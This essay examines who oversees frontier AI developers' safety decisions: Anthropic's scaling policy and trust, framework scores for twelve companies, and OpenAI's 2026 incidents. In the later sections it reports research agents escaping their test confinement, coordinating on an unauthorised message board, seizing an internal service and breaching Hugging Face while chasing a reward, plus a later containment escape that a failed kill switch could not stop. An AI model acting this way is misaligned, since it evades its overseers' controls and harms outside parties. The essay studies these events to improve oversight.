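Critics think Anthropic encouraged that impression. One, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls years of conversations in which Anthropic employees never described the commitments as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones. At most, they said the policy would change as the company learned more. The critic also thinks the policy itself read as unconditional. Karnofsky is right that the exception existed, but it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund agree that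 Anthropic failed to correct a widespread misunderstanding.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They feared that it would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or use the exception to avoid. They also value the new risk reports, especially because these cover some models that only staff use. They still object, mainly that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

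They may underrate what the directors lost. Under the old policy, missing safeguards meant a pause unless someone justified an exception, and a part-time director can fairly easily reject a weak justification. Now the work continues unless someone argues for stopping it. To do that, a director has to notice the problem, understand it and persuade colleagues, often with less information than the managers who oppose a pause.

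### Who approves what

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It gives most of the authority to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, checks that the work has enough resources and receives complaints about breaches. Under this list of duties, the officer both makes decisions and checks them, which outside assessors couldn't confirm or rule out in 2025. The policy doesn't specify who can dismiss the officer or set their pay.

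Suppose that Anthropic trains a model far more capable than its predecessors, gives it to its own researchers and then wants to sell it. The decisions would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the officer approves the relevant decisions. The trust should hear about the model in its regular briefings, which cover training, test results and safeguards, but the policy doesn't define "regular". It gives the board no specific part at this stage.
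2. Staff start using the model. If Anthropic determines that it poses significantly more risk than any model it has publicly analysed, from misalignment or from automating research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The clock starts when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow assessment gives the agents more time at work before outsiders learn of the risk.
3. Anthropic releases the model and publishes an analysis of its risks. The policy doesn't require anyone to show this analysis to the directors or trustees first.
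4. The model appears in the next risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for further development and deployment.
5. The board and the trust promptly receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism. The report must also look back at any internal deployments since the last one and consider whether they still seem reasonable.

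| Decision or event | Who decides | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, internal use and release | Responsible Scaling Officer | No role specified | Briefed regularly |
| Ordinary risk report | Chief executive and officer | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Chief executive, officer, board and trust | Must approve | Must approve |
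| Choice of external reviewer | Anthropic, with the trust's consent | Consulted | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | Decides | Consulted |
| Confirmed breach with a material safety risk | Management investigates and corrects it | Informed promptly | No role specified |

Major models come out every few months, so a release can easily fall between two risk reports. The directors might then formally review it weeks after customers start using it. They could demand to see everything earlier, and perhaps they do, but the policy doesn't require it.

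### When the board and the trust must both agree

The strongest check in the policy concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the danger its models add to that already posed by its rivals' models. Suppose a risk report finds a high chance that Anthropic's agents will sabotage safety research, but the chief executive wants to continue because a competitor's agents are just as dangerous and stopping would achieve little. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the report, so either can block it.

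A veto makes sense here, since almost any company can argue that its rivals are worse. But managers can avoid the veto in at least two ways. They can rate the risk as low, as they did for misalignment in August, in which case they don't need the argument. Or they can admit that the risk is high and justify it by the model's benefits, for instance to medicine. The policy requires Anthropic to explain why the benefits justify the risks, but it doesn't require the board to approve that explanation. It also doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role.

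A simpler rule would require the board's consent whenever the stated risk is above a certain level, whatever the reason for accepting it. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that the board sign off before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a relatively small burden on the company.

The board can make such a change at any time, since it approves revisions to the policy. The policy had five versions between February and July 2026. The trust can't block a revision, although it elects most of the board. Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust its right to regular briefings and its powers over external review.

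### External review

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions remove such information. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable.

That threshold is very high. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold (3 × 3). A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

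In July Anthropic clarified that AI must raise the pace of progress to meet the threshold, and that keeping the pace from falling isn't enough. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without AI's help, and AI keeps it at nine. AI has then doubled the speed, because two years of threefold progress now happen in one, but the company hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is likely to continue and that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. This is a reasonable definition of an acceleration, but it's a poor trigger for outside review, because the company could rely on AI for almost all of its research without ever reaching the threshold.

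The trust can fill this gap by requesting a review of all or part of any risk report at any time. It must also approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and who shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see the report almost in full. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. METR's review of the August argument on misalignment fell short of this standard because Anthropic had the right to veto it.

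The timing of the reviews is a weakness. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Directors who want independent advice before they react may have to wait more than a month, and the model may be in wide use by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. The trust can also ask for a private review, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to disclose that it took place.

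### What employees can tell the board

The other way to bypass the chief executive is through the staff. At least 200 employees receive each risk report in full, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the full version. Anthropic then cut the number to protect its most sensitive information, but the others with regular clearance still receive a version with few redactions.

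Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work for the officer. The board receives a quarterly update that must include complaints Anthropic couldn't confirm, so managers can't keep a complaint from the directors by deciding that it was mistaken. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final say on risk reports. It also doesn't require anyone to pass complaints to the trust.

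About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could discover that the trust never received a report, but it wouldn't check whether a report was accurate. The policy also mentions regular internal reviews, but no internal auditor who answers to the board. Anthropic will need something closer to such an auditor to keep the promises it made in the White House accord.

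The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. As with OpenAI, the law can enforce one of the company's frameworks, but many of its best-known promises are in the other. If the chief executive approved a report without showing it to the trust, that would break the policy but would probably violate California's SB 53 only if the compliance framework contained the same rule.

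### Is the trust a real check?

Supporters of the trust can point out that its trustees elect and can remove most of the board, gain nothing financially from a faster release, and receive the same risk reports as the directors. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in June 2026, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

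Critics say that the founders still run the company, and the prospectus largely supports this. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and two of them sit on the board that oversees them as managers: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board. As a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic can claim exemptions from some requirements for independent directors. But the founders can't use their votes to elect the trust's directors, so they can't vote in a friendlier majority. Their influence should also fade as they leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone.

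Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. According to the prospectus, Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Bernanke is an economist, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. They cover national security and public policy very well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Their three directors on the board came from business: Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

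The trustees could recognise a careful, independent-minded director without understanding reinforcement learning. But they must also decide when to ask for an external review and whether to approve a risk report that excuses a high risk, and for that they need to know which claims to doubt. OpenAI's safety committee has two AI researchers, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Anthropic's trust could also choose an AI researcher, either for its own empty seat or for its next board appointment.

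The most serious criticism is that other people may be able to change the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique from the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule, alter or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. The charter in force before the listing offered some protection because, according to loops, shareholders could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. But the trust agreement, which presumably contained the rules for dissolving or overruling the trust, was still secret in early October, and so was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

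The prospectus addresses part of this criticism. It sets out the trust's power over the board and describes a separate class of shares for employees, which Popular AI says lets them vote on specified protections. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is fairly safe from outside investors who want faster releases, because they can't outvote the founders, but less safe from the founders, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

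In such a dispute, the employees would have the deciding votes. Many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety and might side with the trust. But many also own shares, and they may trust managers they work with every day more than trustees they have never met. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, as Stokel-Walker recalls. Anthropic's trustees would be in a similar position if their directors removed a popular chief executive over a safety warning they couldn't share with the staff.

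## How do the other developers compare?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each created an unusual body to check their managers, and have published enough about it for critics to find its gaps. Most of their rivals belong to large companies with ordinary boards. At several of these companies, outsiders can't tell who would stop a dangerous model or whether the directors would hear about it.

### Scores for 12 safety frameworks

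The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI. In December 2025 SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that never mentioned a subject scored 0% on it, and an exemplary one would score 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment such as "we will". Overall scores ran from 8% (Cohere, a Canadian developer) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

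The median score for governance was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every governance criterion would score 75%, and this 55-point gap was the widest in the study. They suggest that AI developers only have to adopt the risk committees, risk officers and auditors that other industries have long used, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, developers have less excuse for a low score on governance than on any other subject.

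OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on board committees, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% on risk officers for its Responsible Scaling Officer, three companies scored 25% for vaguer roles, and the other eight scored zero. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent audit procedures. The researchers couldn't tell whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedures.

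Naver earned its 90% largely by stating that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, but it scored only 18% for governance as a whole. A smaller developer gives up little by promising this, since it may never train a model dangerous enough to test the promise.

### What the scores measure

The study grades written promises, and a company may do less or more than it promises. Elon Musk's xAI scored 75% for its commitment to publish information about risks, yet it released its Grok 4 model without the test results it had promised. Microsoft scored no more than 10% for board oversight, evidently because its framework contains little about it. But a shareholder proposal in Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Microsoft among the companies that have assigned oversight of AI to a board committee.

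The scores also involve judgement. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 then came second on governance with 38%. The study discloses this, and several researchers reviewed every score, but SaferAI's involvement is still a reason to treat G42's result with some caution.

Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since the study. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a newer index in July 2026, based on evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from A+ to F. The table shows two of their grades beside the older governance scores.

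| Developer | Governance score, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 23% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 21% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C | C- |
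| Alibaba | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | Not graded | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Both assessments rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of the other developers that both cover. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be, because the index's framework grades use SaferAI's indicators and draw on its evidence. Three of the four indicators in the index's "governance and accountability" grade concern whistleblowing, so that grade isn't mainly about boards. Most of the evidence on who makes decisions and who oversees them counts towards the framework grade, which also covers thresholds and safeguards.

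The assessments differ most on Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives it the lowest governance score of the five developers that both assessments cover, but it comes third in the index. SaferAI marks companies down for wording that leaves them discretion, and DeepMind's framework contains a lot of it.

### Google DeepMind and Alphabet

Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind releases a model to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify that function, whereas an earlier version gave examples of bodies, including an AGI Safety Council, that would approve the company's response to a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute found no risk officer, audit function or board committee in the current framework.

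For Google, the relevant board is its parent Alphabet's, which has ten directors, seven of them independent. The board's Risk and Compliance Committee, created as a result of the antitrust settlement, began work in October 2025 and met once that year. Alphabet says the committee oversees the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The risk from a misaligned model could fall into several of these categories, but the description of the committee's job doesn't mention AI.

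The committee can investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with access to all of Alphabet's records and employees, and it can hire advisers without asking managers. It could therefore learn a great deal about a model, but nothing in the description allows it to approve or stop one.

Alphabet's risk committee also has the same three members as its audit committee (Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington), which met 13 times in 2025. A separate agenda for risk is worth having, but Alphabet hasn't assigned any additional directors to the subject.

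### Meta

Meta's April 2026 framework is much clearer about who decides. The Chief AI Officer is responsible for delivering models, approves their release, and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessments. The EU's Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, is meant to keep model delivery and risk assessment separate.

An internal governance team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board oversees the company's compliance. But the Future of Life Institute points out that Meta's framework doesn't specify what power the board has over development or release, and found that it includes no internal or external audit.

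Meta's employees can report breaches anonymously. Their reports go to the governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a complaint about either executive would reach that executive. California's SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring quarterly reports to directors. Staff may still hesitate to use the channel. The index's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases.

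### xAI and SpaceX

In June 2026, the framework in force at xAI dated from August 2025. It did not name anyone to decide on releases, a body to oversee those decisions, or an auditor. Under the framework, xAI could also release a model that did badly on a safety benchmark if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risk.

xAI's February 2025 draft was stricter than the final version it published in August. In the draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. SaferAI also found that xAI had removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. xAI may have had a good reason to drop the thresholds, such as learning that the tests were poor, but it didn't publish one.

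xAI is now part of SpaceX. Musk signed the White House accord on its behalf, so the company has at least promised an independent board committee on AI safety.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

The July 2026 index leaves out these three companies, so the older study is the better source on their frameworks. Microsoft makes designated senior executives responsible for particular risks and reviews its framework every six months. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework doesn't clearly define the job.

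At Amazon, if a test shows that a model has passed one of the company's danger thresholds, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. This rule sensibly prevents the executive who wants the model from being the only one to hear the result, but it doesn't include the directors among the people to be told.

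Nvidia mainly sells chips but also trains models. It scored highest for risk culture, at 75%, because it promises regular safety drills and interviews engineers about early signs of trouble. Its risk teams have the authority to intervene, though SaferAI found their exact roles unclear. Like Amazon, it scored zero for internal audit.

All three companies scored 10% or less for board oversight. A low score doesn't mean their directors ignore AI, as Microsoft's case shows. But if a committee appears only in other company documents, the company may be able to abolish it without violating SB 53.

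### China's developers and Mistral

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three of China's leading developers, had published no safety framework by June 2026, so they had made no public commitment of that kind about who approves a release or what the directors must be told. The Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure at any of them. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the institute's survey. Z.ai answered and described a Safety Center with at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

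Companies in China have less reason to write voluntary policies, because the state regulates them more directly. They must file details of their algorithms with regulators and assess a model's security before release, and fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule covers the most serious risks from advanced AI or explains how to assess them. Directors of Chinese developers therefore have a much stronger legal reason to check that a model's filings are in order than to ask whether the model might evade control.

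The three companies have signed a Chinese industry commitment to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialised teams. Z.ai and the French company Mistral each promised to publish a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but SaferAI reports that neither has done so. Mistral came last in the July index, behind all the Chinese companies.

### A shareholder vote on AI oversight

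On June 5, 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the committee would have overseen significant matters of AI strategy, regulatory risk and compliance with Alphabet's own AI policies. The shareholders who proposed this complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025, while it was investing more than $75 billion a year.

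The shareholder proposal was mainly about human rights and regulation. Directors could have carried it out in full without discussing misalignment, and none of the other nine proposals on the ballot dealt with misalignment.

Alphabet's board opposed the proposal. It replied that all the directors regularly discuss AI strategy, that broad charters let its committees respond to new risks, and that the board has great technical expertise. The first point is fair, since AI is now central to Alphabet's business and too important to leave to three people. But discussions of AI strategy may be mostly about products and revenue, and a full board has little time for test results. Boeing's lack of a board committee for airplane safety counted against its directors in court.

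The argument from expertise is weaker. The board drew particular attention to the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They are the only three directors who aren't independent, and none of them sits on the risk committee.

The proposal did get the board to explain who oversees AI. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that supported the proposal, notes that the board's reply was its first explanation since the October changes. The full board oversees AI, with help from the audit, risk and compensation committees. The risk committee deals with AI "as needed", but the board didn't say who decides when that is.

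Only 3.73% of the votes were in favour. Founder control seems the obvious explanation, because Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which belong to Page and Brin, carry ten votes each:

Class A: 5.82 billion shares × 1 vote = 5.82 billion votes

Class B: 0.836 billion shares × 10 votes = 8.36 billion votes

Class B's share of the vote = 8.36 ÷ (5.82 + 8.36) ≈ 59%

But if every Class B share voted against the proposal, the 3.73% came entirely from the Class A shares, which have 41% of the votes. About 9% of the Class A vote therefore supported it (slightly more if some holders didn't vote), so it would have lost heavily even without the founders' votes. At the same meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote got 31.1%, which by the same calculation is about three-quarters of the Class A vote. Ordinary shareholders were willing to oppose the founders on a question they cared about, but most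 of them either didn't care about the first proposal or were satisfied with the board's answer.

### What founder control means for a committee

Alphabet's shareholders elect every director each year and can remove one without giving a reason. If the risk committee persuaded the board to delay a model that the founders wanted, the founders could soon replace the directors who had voted for that. Anthropic's founders can't replace the directors its trust elects.

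The conflict is sharper at Meta and SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each run their company and control a majority of the votes, so a safety committee would be overseeing the person who can replace its members. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have no shareholder with that power, so their directors have less to fear from any one person, though they may come under more pressure from investors who dislike a delay.

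Founder control can also help if the founder takes the danger seriously, because outside investors can't vote in directors who would release the model sooner. But the committee's strength then depends on one person's opinion, which may change when a rival gets ahead.

A board can make such a change harder to hide by stating in the company's safety framework that the committee can stop a release. The founder could have the framework rewritten, but SB 53 would require the company to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

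## Has board oversight changed what developers did?

A committee that can stop a release may never use that power, or may never hear about the model it ought to stop. The best way to find out is to look at what directors did when something went wrong, and 2026 supplied several cases. In any of them, oversight made a difference only if three things happened:

- A warning reached the directors while there was still time to act on it.
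- The directors used their powers, for instance by demanding more tests or delaying a model.
- The company then did something that its managers wouldn't have done anyway.

Outsiders can rarely tell what managers would have done without board oversight. Boards also keep their minutes confidential, so most of the evidence comes from court testimony, journalists and the companies' own incident reports. Even if a company's report doesn't mention the board, the board may have done a great deal.

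### OpenAI in 2023

The best-known clash between an AI developer's board and its chief executive is now mostly history, since OpenAI has changed its corporate structure and most of the directors who started the clash have left. One safety complaint from that period concerned a version of GPT-4. Microsoft deployed it in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. (Despite its name, this was an internal review group and not a board of directors.)

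Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified about this in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors later criticised his honesty and integrity in testimony. In the directors' view, then, they couldn't count on him to tell them what they needed to know. One director who had voted to fire him also suggested that OpenAI wasn't properly fulfilling its mission, according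 to the news site Piedmont Exedra.

OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A board's legal powers are evidently not enough if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

The episode is less informative about how boards handle dangerous models, because an independent review cited by Stokel-Walker found that a breakdown in trust prompted the firing, not concern about AI safety. Some of the testimony is also partisan, since Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that the company's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

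### What Kolter told the court

The best direct evidence that a developer's directors have held back a model comes from the same trial. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which he chairs, had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain also quotes him as saying that the committee had many other times asked for information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed the model.

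Kolter testified under oath and had taken part in the decisions, so there is little reason to doubt him. The informal delays may matter more than the two formal requests. Managers who expect questions from the committee have a reason to run the extra tests before it asks, and outsiders would never see that effect.

But Kolter gave no dates or reasons. The delays could have lasted two days, while someone finished a document, or two months, while engineers rebuilt a safeguard. The committee also deals with subjects such as chatbots' effects on mental health, so perhaps none of the delays concerned misalignment. And if managers already had doubts about a model, they may have welcomed a reason to wait.

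How strict the committee has been also depends on how many models it reviewed. When Kolter testified, it had existed in its independent form for about 20 months and had formally delayed two models. That would be quite strict if it reviewed one major model every 110 days, or five or six in total, but much less so if it reviewed thirty.

Kolter's statement that the company didn't push back is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. A request to postpone a launch that the company had already promised to customers would be a harder test, but nobody has said publicly whether the committee has made such a request.

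### Ten weeks of warnings

On May 12, 2026, the day Kolter testified, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a file it couldn't find. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but others found the note and replied with their own. Over the following weeks, the service became an unauthorised message board. The table shows what staff saw and decided, based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026).

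| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work continued |
| June 27 | An alert led security responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed the internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff shut the service down, cancelled the agents' access and rebuilt it |
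| July 7 | No new warning | Staff resumed cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Tests continued |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
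| July 20 | Evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

OpenAI publicly disclosed its responsibility on July 21. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Two models were involved, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

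OpenAI connected its own investigation to the attack partly by luck. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials they had found during that investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them while dealing with the attack.

The Hugging Face breach was a case of the reward-seeking problem outside the laboratory, and it harmed another company. The agents were trying to pass a test of hacking ability and broke into the platform to look for the answers. Many of the test's questions may have had no known solution, and the agents rarely gave up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions.

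### Why nobody stopped the tests

The June 27 decision was the best chance to prevent the attack, but it was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so signs of hacking were to be expected, and on-call staff deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless. They seem to have treated the activity as part of the test, when it was a sign that the agents were no longer confined to it.

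The July 7 restart is harder to defend. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research systems. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The June 27 responders had known about the message board, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. The leaders therefore fixed the security hole they knew about and let the tests resume, without realising that they also had a problem with agents working together.

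OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the company's summary, published the same day, says "should have". The summary is right, because staff first saw the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and the three groups that dealt with the problem would probably have stopped the tests if they had shared what they knew.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had decided to concentrate them on training runs and on models its staff used, so they didn't run on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

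A board committee could have asked for a list of everything the monitors didn't cover, even though it couldn't have read the agents' messages itself. The list would have included a test designed to bring out dangerous abilities and run with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off.

### What did the directors know?

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before July 20. Not For Private Gain examined the public record in September and couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. If executives dismissed earlier safety warnings, as The New York Times reported, some warnings went beyond the on-call staff to management but no further.

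OpenAI has said more about the committee's role after the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems, and that the committee was overseeing the company's review. Three days later, a spokesperson repeated to Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI also promised to take the finished review to the committee and to its internal Safety Advisory Group. The technical report says the investigation and the fixes went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, and describes what each body does.

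The report doesn't say when a director first heard of the problem, what the committee asked, or whether the committee changed the response. Outsiders can't tell from regular briefings alone whether the directors rejected many of management's proposals or only listened.

Neither of the two investigations into the incident covered these questions. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the May sighting, the June decision and most of the July response. OpenAI's own report concentrates on technical lessons and leaves the handling of early warnings to a separate review, which was still going on in late August.

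The narrow brief made sense because METR and Redwood specialise in how AI models behave, and the agents' most dangerous behaviour came in that week. But the committee could have asked someone else to investigate the managers' decisions, and it still could. Publishing the findings would do more for the committee's reputation than another statement about regular briefings.

Regulators may not provide the missing information either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the damage. The lawsuits and investigations that followed could eventually make the committee's papers public, and several state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

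Telling the directors might not have prevented the attack. If the committee had heard only about the June 27 alert and the staff's view that the test could continue, part-time directors would probably have agreed. They would have been much more useful on July 6 if they had received a one-page list of all three warnings with a request to restart the tests the next day. The obvious question would then have been why agents kept turning up where they weren't supposed to be.

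### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. By July 25 it had stopped all work with the research model mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the new safeguards with reporters (Fortune, 2026). When monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The June 27 test continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless someone could show that the alert was false.

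OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Managers will be tempted to cut this share when chips are scarce, so it would be useful for directors to see the figure every quarter.

The August changes didn't prevent another incident. On September 20, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, a research model in training got limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. It also said it would never resume the research model's training run, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). That run already penalised escape attempts, and the company would start a new one with more safeguards against such behaviour.

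Monitoring flagged this incident, described earlier, within minutes, but stopping it took hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI had at least become faster at noticing trouble; warnings in May and June had gone unheeded for weeks.

OpenAI's November safeguards also include a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure doesn't include the time people spend deciding whether to give the order, which was probably a large part of the five and a half hours in July.

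OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes using its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environments before frontier training resumed. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

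### A delayed release

The delay of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model comes closest to the ideal. On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

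The concern was about misalignment, it came from staff, and the company acted on it before the release. The timing made that decision easier. The delay came a week after a containment failure and a day before OpenAI's president was due at the White House to sign the safety accord, so managers who ignored their researchers that week would have looked reckless. The same decision would be more impressive in a quiet month with a rival's launch approaching.

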